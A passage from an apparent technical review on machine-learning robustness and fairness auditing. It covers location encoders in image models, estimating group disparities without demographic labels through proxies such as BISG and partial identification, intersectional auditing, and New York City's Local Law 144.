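On every dataset, the best version without group labels beat Group DRO, which uses them. On FMoW, the best version gained 8.2 points over ERM, and concatenation without labels gained 5.2. On the other three datasets, adding group labels barely improved the best result.

Location helped most on species classification, where it also raised average accuracy from 58.8% with ERM to 74.6% with label-free concatenation. This is probably because similar species often live in different places, so location can help tell them apart when the photograph isn't enough. The iNat-Biomes scores are probably a little too high for all the methods, because the validation and test sets are the same and Crasto and Rolf used validation accuracy to decide when to stop training.

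Some versions did worse than ERM. FiLM lowered worst-group accuracy on both photograph datasets, with or without group labels. D3G with the WRAP encoder scored 47.0% on iNat-Biomes, 6 points below ERM. The best fusion method differed across datasets, and Crasto and Rolf leave open why.

A developer without group labels therefore has to choose a version by average performance. On three of the datasets, the label-free version with the highest test average also had the best worst-group result. On FMoW, however, ERM had the highest average accuracy of the label-free versions (67.1%, compared with 66.0% for concatenation) but the lowest worst-group accuracy.

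Coordinates can sometimes supply the missing labels as well. Crasto and Rolf had no biome labels for the species photographs, so they looked up each photograph's coordinates on a map of ecoregions. A developer can find the continent or country in the same way, but can't tell from the coordinates which map shows the groups that matter.

### Which parts of the model matter?

To test whether coordinates add anything to group labels, Crasto and Rolf replaced the location encoder with one learned vector per group. With concatenation, worst-group accuracy on iNat-Biomes was 49.9% with the group vectors and 71.1% with GeoCLIP. On PovertyMap, the correlation was 0.40 with the group vectors and 0.54 with GeoCLIP. Coordinates can distinguish places within a biome that share the same group label. The gain was much smaller on FMoW (from 50.9% to 52.0%), where WRAP did worse than the group vectors.

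The domain-prediction loss had a smaller effect. It improved worst-group performance in 21 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 4, but many of the differences were within the variation between runs. The largest gain was 5.9 points, for FiLM on iNat-Biomes. On the same dataset, giving the loss a high weight $\alpha$ made concatenation with a pretrained encoder perform worse than it did without the loss, perhaps because the high weight disrupted what the encoder had already learned.

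Pretraining the encoder may not be essential. With label-free concatenation, an encoder initialized from random sine and cosine waves and not pretrained on images scored 0.53 on PovertyMap and 70.5% on iNat-Biomes. GeoCLIP, which is pretrained, scored 0.53 and 70.7%. SatCLIP, which is also pretrained, scored lower than both.

### New regions

Most of these results come from regions that also appear in the training data. PovertyMap is an exception because its test countries are new, and coordinates still helped. But other tests show that coordinates can do harm outside the training region.

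Xie and colleagues trained a model to recognize cropland in Iowa, Missouri and Illinois, then tested it in Indiana and Kentucky. Adding coordinates and vegetation measurements as inputs raised accuracy in the training states from 94.5% to 95.3%, but lowered it in the new states from 90.3% to 84.2%. Adding only the vegetation measurements raised accuracy in the new states by 1.5 points, so the coordinates caused the drop. The model can interpolate between training locations within the training states, but in Kentucky it has to extend the local patterns it learned to unfamiliar coordinates.

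Pretrained location encoders transfer to new regions better than raw coordinates do. Karimzadeh, Wang and Crooks (2025), in *Performance and Generalizability Impacts of Incorporating Geolocation into Deep Learning*, estimated daily air pollution across the United States. Raw coordinates and GeoCLIP, a pretrained encoder, both helped when the test locations were scattered among the training locations. They then divided the country like a checkerboard, training on squares of one colour and testing on the other. In this test, raw coordinates made the estimates worse, with or without conversion to sines and cosines. GeoCLIP gave the best results with squares 8 degrees wide, but with 16-degree squares a model without any location did slightly better.

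The test squares in that experiment were held out of the pollution model's training but not GeoCLIP's, which used photographs from all over the world. GeoCLIP's vectors are less reliable where photographs are sparse, as in the Mountain West. The pollution map made with GeoCLIP had speckled patterns in some rural and mountainous areas, which Karimzadeh and colleagues attribute partly to this sparse coverage.

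The encoder can lose its advantage when it is retrained for a new task. *Using Multiple Input Modalities Can Improve Data-Efficiency* (Rao and Rolf, 2025) added a SatCLIP vector to a model that classifies land cover in Europe, and tested it on areas separate from the training areas. The table shows average precision. In the last column, the model gets an extra trainable vector with no location information.

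| Share of training data | No location | SatCLIP, frozen | SatCLIP, retrained | Extra vector without location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51.1 | 55.6 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| 20% | 64.5 | 66.8 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| 100% | 69.5 | 70.3 | 66.0 | 66.5 |

With all the training data, using the retrained encoder was worse than using no location. Its vectors had become very different between countries, and Rao and Rolf suggest that the model was overfitting to them. But an extra vector with no location information did almost as badly, so location can't be the whole explanation. The frozen encoder helped at every training set size, and most when data were scarce.

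### Missing, blurred or wrong coordinates

Crasto and Rolf assume that every image has correct coordinates, both in training and in use, and they don't test what happens otherwise. Their model can't make predictions without coordinates. To handle missing coordinates, a developer could hide the coordinates of some training images at random and teach the model a special "unknown" vector to use in their place, or keep a separate model that uses only the image. Filling the gaps with zeros would be a bad solution, because latitude 0 and longitude 0 is a real place in the Atlantic off West Africa.

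People or places without coordinates need a separate check, since coordinates are rarely missing at random. People may withhold an address, for example, because it can serve as a proxy for race. If one group withholds addresses more often than others, its members will more often get the less accurate prediction made without coordinates.

The effect of blurred coordinates depends on the scale of the blur and of the encoder. Karimzadeh and colleagues' general formula expands coordinates into waves, each half as long as the one before. The first wave repeats about every 12,700 km and the tenth about every 25 km, so an error of 12 km hardly changes the first but reverses the sign of the tenth. An error that size would rarely put an image on the wrong continent, but could easily move it from a city to the countryside.

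A large error in the coordinates can cause a model to misclassify a clear image. If someone records New York's longitude without its minus sign, the coordinates point to Kyrgyzstan. Suppose a Geo Priors model scores a photograph of an American bird at 0.9 for the correct species and 0.05 for a similar Asian species. If the location scores for Kyrgyzstan are 0.01 for the American species and 0.5 for the Asian one, multiplying the image and location scores gives 0.009 and 0.025, so the model chooses the Asian species.

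A model that uses metadata only to form training groups is safer in this respect, because errors in new metadata can't affect its predictions. But errors in the training metadata can still lead it to use a spurious feature. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, suppose that wrong timestamps place 20% of each domain's examples in the other domain. $X_2$ then matches the label 82% and 88% of the time in the recorded domains, instead of 80% and 90%. The penalty for using both features falls from 0.0085 to 0.0030. With $\lambda = 50$, their total loss is 0.51, which is below the 0.56 for $X_1$ alone, so the method would use the spurious feature. Doubling $\lambda$ would correct this, but the developer would need to know that the timestamps were wrong.

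## Can fairness be measured when group membership is unknown?

Without group labels, an auditor can usually narrow a disparity down to a range, but can't measure it exactly. The range is often too wide to show which group is worse off. To get a single figure, the auditor needs true group labels for at least some people, or an assumption about how a decision-maker treats people from different groups who look alike in the data.

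Most of this section concerns the simplest disparity, the difference between two groups' approval rates:

$$\delta = P(\text{approved} \mid a) - P(\text{approved} \mid b)$$

### Predicting race from surname and address

US auditors often estimate race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed to study disparities in care. As Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, it combines two facts about a person:

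$$P(\text{race } k \mid \text{surname and area}) = \frac{s_k\, g_k}{\sum_j s_j\, g_j}$$

Here $s_k$ is the share of people with that surname who belong to race $k$, and $g_k$ is the share of all people of race $k$ who live in that area. The sum covers every race. Both shares usually come from census data.

Suppose there are only two groups, and 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are White. A person with that surname lives in an area that is home to 0.05% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its White residents. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives $0.30 \times 0.05 = 0.015$ and $0.70 \times 0.01 = 0.007$, so the probability that the person is Black is $0.015/0.022 = 68\%$. A later version, BIFSG, adds the first name. If this person's first name is twice as common among White people as among Black people, the probability falls to 52%.

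The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This isn't quite true, since relatives who share a surname often live near each other. But even perfectly accurate probabilities don't determine the gap in approval rates.

### Definite labels and probabilities

Consider an auditor who knows only which of two districts each loan applicant lives in, and each group's share of the applicants there.

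| | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Group a | 400 (80%) | 100 (20%) |
| Group b | 100 (20%) | 400 (80%) |
| Approved | 350 (70%) | 200 (40%) |

One option is thresholding, which assigns a person to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, everyone in District 1 counts as group a and everyone in District 2 as group b. The estimated gap is then $70 - 40 = 30$ points.

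The other option is to count each person partly in each group, in proportion to the probabilities. The approval rates are then

$$a: \frac{0.8 \times 350 + 0.2 \times 200}{500} = 64\% \qquad b: \frac{0.2 \times 350 + 0.8 \times 200}{500} = 46\%$$

and the gap is 18 points. The two methods use the same data and the same probabilities, but one gap is two thirds larger than the other.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out when each method goes wrong. Thresholding misclassifies people in ways that are related to the outcome. In the example, it counts members of group b who live in the district with more approvals as group a, and members of group a who live in the other district as group b. Both errors tend to widen the estimated gap.

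The next table shows two lending policies that Chen and colleagues invented to illustrate this. Each group has 100 applicants; 70 in group a and 30 in group b live in the richer neighbourhood. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Policy | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
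| Approve group b 10 points more often than group a within each neighbourhood | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

Weighting gives the right answer for the first policy because neighbours have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to, but it fails for the second because their chance of approval depends on their group.

### The error in the weighted estimate

With plenty of data, the error in the weighted approval rate for group $u$ is

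$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}(\mathbb{1}[A = u],\, Y \mid Z)\big]}{P(A = u)}$$

where $A$ is the true group, $Y$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and $Z$ is the proxy (here the district). The covariance is positive if members of group $u$ are more likely to get approval than their neighbours, and the weighted estimate for the group is then too low.

In the two-district example, let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the amounts by which group a's approval rate exceeds group b's within each district. The covariance is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times d_1 = 0.16\,d_1$ in District 1 and $0.16\,d_2$ in District 2. Averaging these and dividing by the group's share of applicants (one half) gives an error of $0.16(d_1 + d_2)$ for each group, in opposite directions. So, in percentage points,

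$$\text{true gap} = 18 + 0.32\,(d_1 + d_2)$$

If the lender approves group a 10 points more often than group b in both districts, the true gap is 24.4 points. If it approves group b 10 points more often, the true gap is 11.6 points. The weighted estimate is 18 points in both cases, because the method assumes that the lender approves both groups at the same rate within each district. This is a particular problem for an auditor looking for discrimination between neighbours.

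Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include self-reported race. They predicted race from the census tract alone, because the public data omit surnames. Thresholding overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them.

Thresholding's errors were mainly in its estimates for the minority groups. Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts where their own group predominated had lower approval rates than those living elsewhere, and thresholding counted mostly applicants from those tracts. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% made this worse and left 63% of applicants unlabeled, up from 6.5%. The error was smaller at the lower cut-off because two opposing errors happened to offset each other in these data, so lowering the cut-off isn't a reliable remedy.

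### The range that the data allow

An auditor can also determine which gaps are possible, an approach called partial identification. In the two-district example, this requires finding the smallest and largest numbers of group a applicants who could have been approved.

1. In District 1, the lender rejected 150 people. If all of them were in group a, it approved $400 - 150 = 250$ members of that group. If none of group b got a loan, all 350 approvals went to group a.
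2. In District 2, all 200 approvals could have gone to group b, leaving none for group a. At the other extreme, all 100 members of group a got a loan.
3. Group a therefore had between 250 and 450 approvals, and group b had the rest of the 550.

| | Fewest approvals for group a | Most approvals for group a |
|---|---|---|
| Group a | 250 of 500 (50%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| Group b | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
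| Gap | −10 points | +70 points |

Every whole-number split between these extremes is consistent with the data, so the auditor can't even tell which group has the higher approval rate.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved the general result. If group a has share $p_z$ of the people with proxy value $z$, and a share $y_z$ of those people get approval, then the share who are both in group a and approved satisfies

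$$\max(0,\; p_z + y_z - 1) \;\le\; P(a, \text{approved} \mid z) \;\le\; \min(p_z,\; y_z)$$

Applying this to each proxy value and adding up the results gives the exact range when there are two groups. The range shrinks to a single value only if, for practically every proxy value, the proxy determines either the group or the decision. Having more applicants doesn't narrow the range. With a million people in each district and the same percentages, it would still run from −10 to +70.

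The same problem affects measures that account for who deserved approval. For example, to compare approval rates among applicants who would repay, an auditor must also know how many such applicants each group has, and the data don't show that either.

### Narrowing the range

The 18-point estimate comes from assuming that group and decision are unrelated among people with the same proxy value. In the example, this assumption, called conditional independence, means that both groups have an approval rate of 70% in District 1 and 40% in District 2. Kallus and colleagues consider it unrealistic for most audits, because a surname and an address rarely account for everything that connects race with a lending decision.

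The assumption that decisions are independent of race given the proxy can hold exactly if an algorithm makes the decisions and the proxy includes all of its inputs, because two people with the same inputs then get the same decision. But the auditor would also need to know the racial make-up of people with each combination of inputs. Census data can't provide this if the inputs include credit scores, which a census doesn't record.

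Weaker assumptions can still be useful. The table applies some of them to the example.

| Assumption | Possible gap |
|---|---|
| None | −10 to +70 points |
| Group b never has the higher approval rate within a district | 18 to 70 points |
| Approval rates differ by at most 10 points within each district | 11.6 to 24.4 points |
| Approval rates are equal within each district | 18 points |

Under the formula for the true gap, the disparity would disappear only if the lender approved group b about 28 points more often than group a in both districts, or had some equivalent combination of preferences. Someone who knows the lender may be able to rule that out, even though the data can't.

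A better proxy narrows the range without any such assumption. If group a made up 95% of District 1 and 5% of District 2, and the numbers of approvals stayed the same, the gap would have to be between 20 and 40 points. The auditor could then be sure there was a disparity without knowing anyone's group.

Real proxies are often much weaker than this. Kallus and colleagues computed ranges for 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to predict race. All the ranges for one race against the others contained the true gap, but they were wide and included zero. County was more informative than income, and using both added very little. Assuming that people with similar incomes have similar patterns of race and approval narrowed the range for income only slightly. Surnames might have helped, but the data didn't include them. In a second study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin,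 genetic data predicted race well enough to give narrow ranges.

### Combining a bank's data with a census

Sometimes the auditor has the model itself. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose model uses savings and occupation. The bank knows each customer's savings and occupation, but not their ethnicity. A census shows how occupation and ethnicity are related, but doesn't cover savings.

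If the model used only occupation, these two datasets would be enough to calculate each ethnic group's approval rate. Because it also uses savings, the auditor needs to know how savings differ between ethnic groups within each occupation. The simplest option is to assume that they don't differ, which is the conditional independence assumption again. Alternatively, the auditor can find the joint distributions of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fit both datasets, then calculate the disparity under each.

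Ramineni and colleagues tested the second approach on 25,000 simulated cases. In most of these, the two datasets differed slightly on the variable they shared. The range always contained the true disparity.

They also used the average of the possible disparities as a single estimate. For the gap in approval rates, its error averaged only −0.2 points but had a standard deviation of 15 points, so the estimate isn't much use for auditing one bank. The small average error may also depend on the simulation, which drew the true populations at random. Real differences in savings between ethnic groups have causes, and could consistently push the estimate in one direction.

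The method is still at an early stage. The simulations used three binary variables, and computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Proxy race in regression audits

Lenders and insurers often audit their prices with a regression that estimates how much more one group pays than another after adjusting for factors such as age. Xin and colleagues studied the effect of using predicted race instead of true race in such a regression.

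Without other factors in the regression, mislabelling mixes the groups together. Let $n_{k \to j}$ be the number of people in group $k$ whom the proxy places in group $j$, and let $\tilde n_j$ be everyone it places there. If the true average price in group $k$ is $\beta_k$, mixing alone would give group $j$ an average of

$$\frac{1}{\tilde n_j}\sum_k n_{k \to j}\, \beta_k$$

This usually makes the groups look more alike. But actual estimates can differ from this formula, because the people the proxy mislabels may not pay prices typical of their group.

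Xin and colleagues tested this on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose registration records include self-reported race. They matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same ZIP code. BIFSG labeled each voter with the most probable group. The table shows how much more each group would pay per month than White voters.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic |
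|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported race | $2.04 | $2.66 | $3.55 |
| Predicted race, effect of mixing alone | $1.68 | $1.71 | $2.52 |
| Predicted race, actual estimate | $1.77 | $3.42 | $3.32 |

The proxy inflated the Black–White gap by 29%, although mixing alone would have shrunk it by about a third. The other two gaps shrank slightly. Adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment didn't remove the inflation. The adjusted Black–White gap was $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with predicted race.

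The likely reason is that the errors depend on where people live. BIFSG tends to give people the label of their ZIP code's largest group, so the voters it labels Black come disproportionately from ZIP codes with many Black residents. If premiums are higher in those places, the estimated gap grows. The premiums here are local averages, not what individuals pay, so the size of the effect could differ in an insurer's own records.

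The proxy's accuracy can also look better than it is. Of the voters it labelled Black, 74% were Black, but it correctly labelled only 65% of all Black voters and labelled 32% of them White. The paper proves that mislabelling reduces the differences between groups when errors in opposite directions balance, and it describes the errors between Black and White voters as comparatively balanced. But the proxy labelled 140,072 Black voters as White and only 82,036 White voters as Black.

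### Fairness on a proxy

A company might try to avoid these problems by making its model fair to the predicted groups. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that the model may still be unfair to the true groups. They call the result folklore because they couldn't find an earlier proof.

The proof is a counterexample with two equally large groups and a single feature $x$ between 0 and 1. The proxy assigns each person to the more probable group.

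| Value of $x$ | Share of group + | Share of group − | Predicted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 80% | 0% | + |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0% | 60% | − |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20% | 40% | − |

People are spread evenly within each row. Before correction, a person's score is $x$, so the predicted groups have very different scores. To equalize them, the model adds 0.3 to scores up to 0.5 and subtracts 0.2 from the rest. Both predicted groups then have scores spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8, so an audit using predicted labels would find no disparity.

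The true groups still differ because the proxy puts a fifth of group + in the wrong group, and these people all have high values of $x$. The people who now score from 0.3 to 0.55 are those with $x$ between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.5 and 0.75. They include 40% of group + (half of its 80%) and 60% of group −.

In a second counterexample, a model is fair when it receives the true group as an input but unfair when it receives the predicted group instead, with 25% of one group and 50% of the other in the upper half of the scores. The proof doesn't show that proxies always fail in these ways, and a very accurate proxy would leave little room for error. Generali Lince and colleagues propose a correction that uses the probability of belonging to each group instead of a definite label. The correction aligned the groups much better in their simulations, but estimating the probabilities requires some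 data with true group labels.

### Asking people

The most direct alternative is a voluntary survey. Chen and colleagues note that US lenders may ask applicants to state their race voluntarily, on the understanding that the answer won't affect the decision and will be used only to check compliance.

Even a small survey that asks applicants their group can be more informative than a proxy for every applicant's group. Suppose the true approval rates in the two-district example are 64% and 46%. If 200 randomly chosen applicants all stated their group, the margin of error on the estimated approval gap would be about 12 points. That is a range about 24 points wide, compared with 80 points using the proxy alone.

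People choose whether to answer, which can bias the measured gap. Suppose 60% of group a respond regardless of the lender's decision, but in group b 60% of approved applicants respond and only 30% of rejected ones do. Group b's responses then come from 138 approved and 81 rejected applicants, an approval rate of 63%, and the measured gap shrinks from 18 points to 1. Asking before the decision makes this bias less likely, but people who expect a rejection may still be less willing to answer.

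Many people have reasons not to disclose their group membership. In their survey of fairness with incomplete demographic data, Wang and colleagues mention job applicants who withhold their gender in fields dominated by the opposite sex because they fear discrimination. Patients may keep their race from a health insurer for the same reason. An organization that holds such data could also leak them or use them for another purpose.

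Using proxies for group membership still raises the privacy objection. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) assigns a probable race to anyone whose surname and address are known, including people who chose not to state their race, and people can't correct an assignment they don't know about.

### Keeping the data apart

A trusted third party can hold the sensitive data instead. Xin and colleagues point to a 2023 UK government report that discusses such intermediaries. In a lending audit, the intermediary would hold applicants' ethnicity, receive the lender's decisions and return only the approval rate for each group, so the lender would never see anyone's ethnicity. Someone still has to collect the data, and people have to trust the intermediary.

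Encrypted linkage reduces the need for that trust. The lender and the holder of the ethnicity data each encrypt their records, then use a protocol that matches them and reveals only the totals. In 2018, Chen and colleagues cited the lack of secure protocols as one reason auditors had to predict race instead.

Totals can also reveal private information. If a branch had only one applicant from some group, an approval rate of 0% for that group shows that the lender rejected that person. Withholding or adding random noise to the results for small groups protects privacy but makes it harder to detect discrimination against those groups. Linkage also produces errors, because people move and change their names. If these errors are more common in one group, the audit may miss some of that group's members.

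### What the law allows

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and several other sensitive characteristics. As an exception, Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which became law in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't be enough. Providers must limit access to the data, document why they needed it, and delete it after correcting the bias or when the retention period ends. They must also keep the data from other parties, which makes it hard to use a trusted third party under this exception.

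In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to organizations that use them, as well as those that provide them. Auditors therefore need to check which version of the Act is in force when they audit.

In the United States, mortgage lenders must collect applicants' race and ethnicity, while Regulation B generally bars other lenders from doing so. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG predictions of race to support a 2013 case against the car lender Ally, which ended in a $98 million settlement. Similar cases against other car lenders followed until 2016, and critics questioned whether predicted race was good enough evidence. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcement based on disparate impact, where a policy that looks neutral harms a group.

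Some states have addressed fairness in insurance. In July 2024, New York's financial regulator encouraged insurers to test their underwriting and pricing for disparities. It doesn't expect them to collect additional sensitive data, and it allows them to infer group membership using accepted statistical methods.

In 2021, Colorado passed a law against unfair discrimination in insurers' use of data and algorithms. A draft regulation from 2023 would require life insurers to predict applicants' race with BIFSG every year and run a regression like the ones Xin and colleagues studied. An insurer would have to investigate further if a disparity was both large enough and statistically significant. In 2024, an industry group proposed a more flexible test that would detect only disparities the insurer's model doesn't already account for.

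Statistical significance is a weak safeguard here, because it accounts for chance but not for errors in the proxy. With 1.85 million people, as in the North Carolina data, chance has little effect on the estimated gap, so a gap that the proxy has inflated by 29% can easily be statistically significant.

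## How do group definitions change what an audit finds?

Two audits of the same decisions can reach different conclusions because they divide people into groups differently. One may find a large disparity where the other finds none, or identify a different group as the worst off. This can happen even when the auditors know everyone's race and sex, so better proxies for those labels wouldn't prevent it.

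### Disparities that cancel out

Suppose hiring software screens 400 applicants, with 100 in each combination of race and sex. The table shows the share it selects.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| White | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An audit by race can find the same selection rate for Black and White applicants, and an audit by sex can find the same rate for men and women, even when Black men and White women are four times as likely to be selected as Black women and White men.

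*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme version of this example, in which a classifier accepts every Black man and every White woman and nobody else. The paper calls this problem fairness gerrymandering, but it needn't be deliberate. In the paper's experiments, standard training methods produced similar disparities on real data.

Auditing all four combinations would reveal the problem here. But if the software also treated older and younger applicants differently, those differences could cancel out within each combination in the same way, so the auditor has to decide how finely to divide the groups.

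### Auditing many groups at once

The number of possible groups grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 full combinations, and they define 59,048 groups if a group can depend on only some of the attributes, as "Black women" does. An auditor also can't demand equal treatment for every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect classifier does badly on the set of people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule can pick out from the protected attributes. They score the disparity for a group $g$ as

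$$\alpha_g \times |r_g - r|$$

where $\alpha_g$ is the group's share of the population, $r_g$ is its selection rate and $r$ is the overall selection rate. A classifier passes if no group in the collection scores above a chosen limit $\gamma$. In the example, Black women score $0.25 \times |0.20 - 0.50| = 0.075$. A similar formula compares false positive rates.

Multiplying the gap between a group's selection rate and the overall rate by the group's share of applicants gives small groups little protection. If the limit is 0.01 and the overall selection rate is 50%, the software could reject every member of a group that makes up 1% of applicants and stay within the limit, since the score would be only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

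An audit has to make some allowance of this kind, because small groups can have extreme rates by chance. Suppose there are ten applicants in each of the 1,024 combinations, and the software decides on each applicant by a fair coin toss. The chance that it selects none of the ten in a combination is 1 in 1,024. On average, one combination will have nobody selected and another will have everybody selected, even though the software treats all applicants alike.

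Kearns and colleagues prove that the sample needed to estimate every group's score to within $\epsilon$ is roughly proportional to $d/\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of yes-or-no attributes. Going from 10 attributes to 20 therefore about doubles the sample, even though the number of possible attribute combinations rises from about a thousand to a million. But $\epsilon$ is the error in a score weighted by group size. An error of 0.005 in that score corresponds to 2 percentage points in the selection rate of a group that makes up a quarter of the population, and to 50 points for a group that makes up 1%. A sample large enough for the theorem can therefore be far too small to give a useful estimate of a small group's selection rate.

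The other limit is computation, since 20 attributes give about 3.5 billion groups to check. An auditor can instead train a classifier to predict the software's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the classifier does much better than chance, its rule identifies a group that the software treats differently. In the example, the rule "Black man or White woman" predicts 80% of the decisions, 30 points better than chance. Kearns and colleagues prove that such a rule always reveals a group with a score of at least half that margin. Here, half the margin is 0.15, which is exactly the score of Black men and White women together.

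A fast auditing method would provably also solve a learning problem that researchers believe is hard in the worst case. So under standard assumptions, no algorithm can audit every combination of attributes in polynomial time on every dataset.

Ordinary learning methods can work well in practice. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for badly treated groups in a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes. This helped them train classifiers with approximately equal false positive rates across a very large collection of groups. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also describes the problem as hard in the worst case but manageable with standard methods.

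However, a search can miss a disparity that exists. In the example, a logistic regression with race and sex as separate inputs would detect no disparity, because neither one predicts the decision by itself. The auditor would have to include their interaction to find the disparity.

### Merging groups and moving boundaries

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of automated hiring tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes two worked examples that show how much the grouping matters. Both use the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The first example has 2,571 applicants.

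| Grouping | Worst group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | 0.979 |
| Race or ethnicity | Black applicants | 0.84 |
| Both combined | Native American or Alaska Native women | 0.789 |
| Both combined, without groups under 2% | Black men | 0.806 |

The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only the third grouping gives such a ratio, and that ratio depends on 17 women, of whom the tool selected 7. If the tool had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90, and they would have ranked fourth of the 14 groups instead of last.

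Merging these women with the men in the same racial category gives 18 selected out of 41 and a ratio of 0.84. The merged group's rate is more reliable, but merging requires assuming that the tool treats the men and women alike, which an audit should check.

In the second example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and a group's rate is the share of its members who score above the overall median. When applicants are grouped by race, White applicants have the lowest ratio, 0.58. When they are grouped by both race and sex, Asian women have the lowest ratio, 0.33, based on only 12 women, 3 of whom scored above the median.

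A group's ratio can also change when its own rate doesn't. In the second example, the rate is 50% for Black applicants overall and for Black men and Black women separately. But their ratio is 0.78 in the table by race and 0.67 in the combined table, because the highest group rate rises from 64% (Hispanic applicants) to 75% (Hispanic men).

Regional boundaries have a similar effect. Suppose a model for satellite images covers four zones of equal size, with accuracies of 90%, 50%, 60% and 80% from north to south. If an auditor combines the two northern zones into one region and the two southern zones into another, both regions have an accuracy of 70%, and the audit finds no gap between them.

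| Northern region | Accuracy in the north | Accuracy in the south | Worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| First zone | 90% | 63% | South |
| First two zones | 70% | 70% | Neither |
| First three zones | 67% | 80% | North |

Depending on where the boundary between regions is drawn, an audit finds that the worst region is the south, the north or neither. With all three divisions, the audit misses that the model is right only half the time in the second zone.

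### New York City's Local Law 144

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, employers may use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the United States.

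The auditor must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The combined ratios would expose the disparity in the four-cell example, where Black women and White men have an impact ratio of 0.25. The rule doesn't require auditors to examine other attributes, such as age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio.

Auditors leave out applicants whose sex or race is unknown, but must report how many they left out. The first worked example leaves out 250. If all of them were women the tool had rejected, the impact ratio for women would be 0.81 instead of 0.979. Publishing how many of the 250 the tool selected would narrow the range of possible ratios, but the rule doesn't require this.

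If a group makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave it out of the impact ratios. The summary must include a justification for the omission, along with the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio. But a percentage is a poor test of whether a group is large enough to measure. An auditor could leave out a group of 51 people in the first example, but not a group of four in the second, which has only 168 applicants.

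The auditor may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide disparities just as averaging over race or sex can. If a tool selects 80% of men and 20% of women at one employer, and the reverse at another with as many applicants of each sex, the pooled selection rate is 50% for both men and women.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they published only 19 audits in its first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

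In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency responsible had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the state's reviewers found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. In addition, 75% of the reviewers' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

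The law is still in force, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients, reports that the agency has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. The note also advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

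### Do missing labels change an audit's recommendation?

Some audits also compare several ways of reducing a disparity and recommend one. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, a paper revised in 2026, tested whether missing labels for race and sex change the recommendation. The simulated audits chose among five methods:

- ordinary training (ERM);
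- feature mixing, which creates extra training examples by blending existing ones from different states and years;
- protected-group mixing, which does the same across protected groups;
- reweighing, which weights each example according to its group and class;
- threshold optimization, which gives each group its own cut-off so that the groups have similar true positive and false positive rates.

Tomar used data from US census surveys. Four prediction tasks, including income and employment, 28 ways of dividing the data by year or state, and five random seeds gave 560 combinations. Tomar ran each under eleven scenarios. One kept every label, seven kept between 0% and 80% of labels at random, and three kept labels four times as often for one large race-by-sex group as for everyone else. Each audit produced a recommendation under four criteria, such as worst-group accuracy.

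Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons with the fully labelled audit, but rerunning a fully labelled audit with a different seed changed it in 53.8%. The table shows results for some scenarios.

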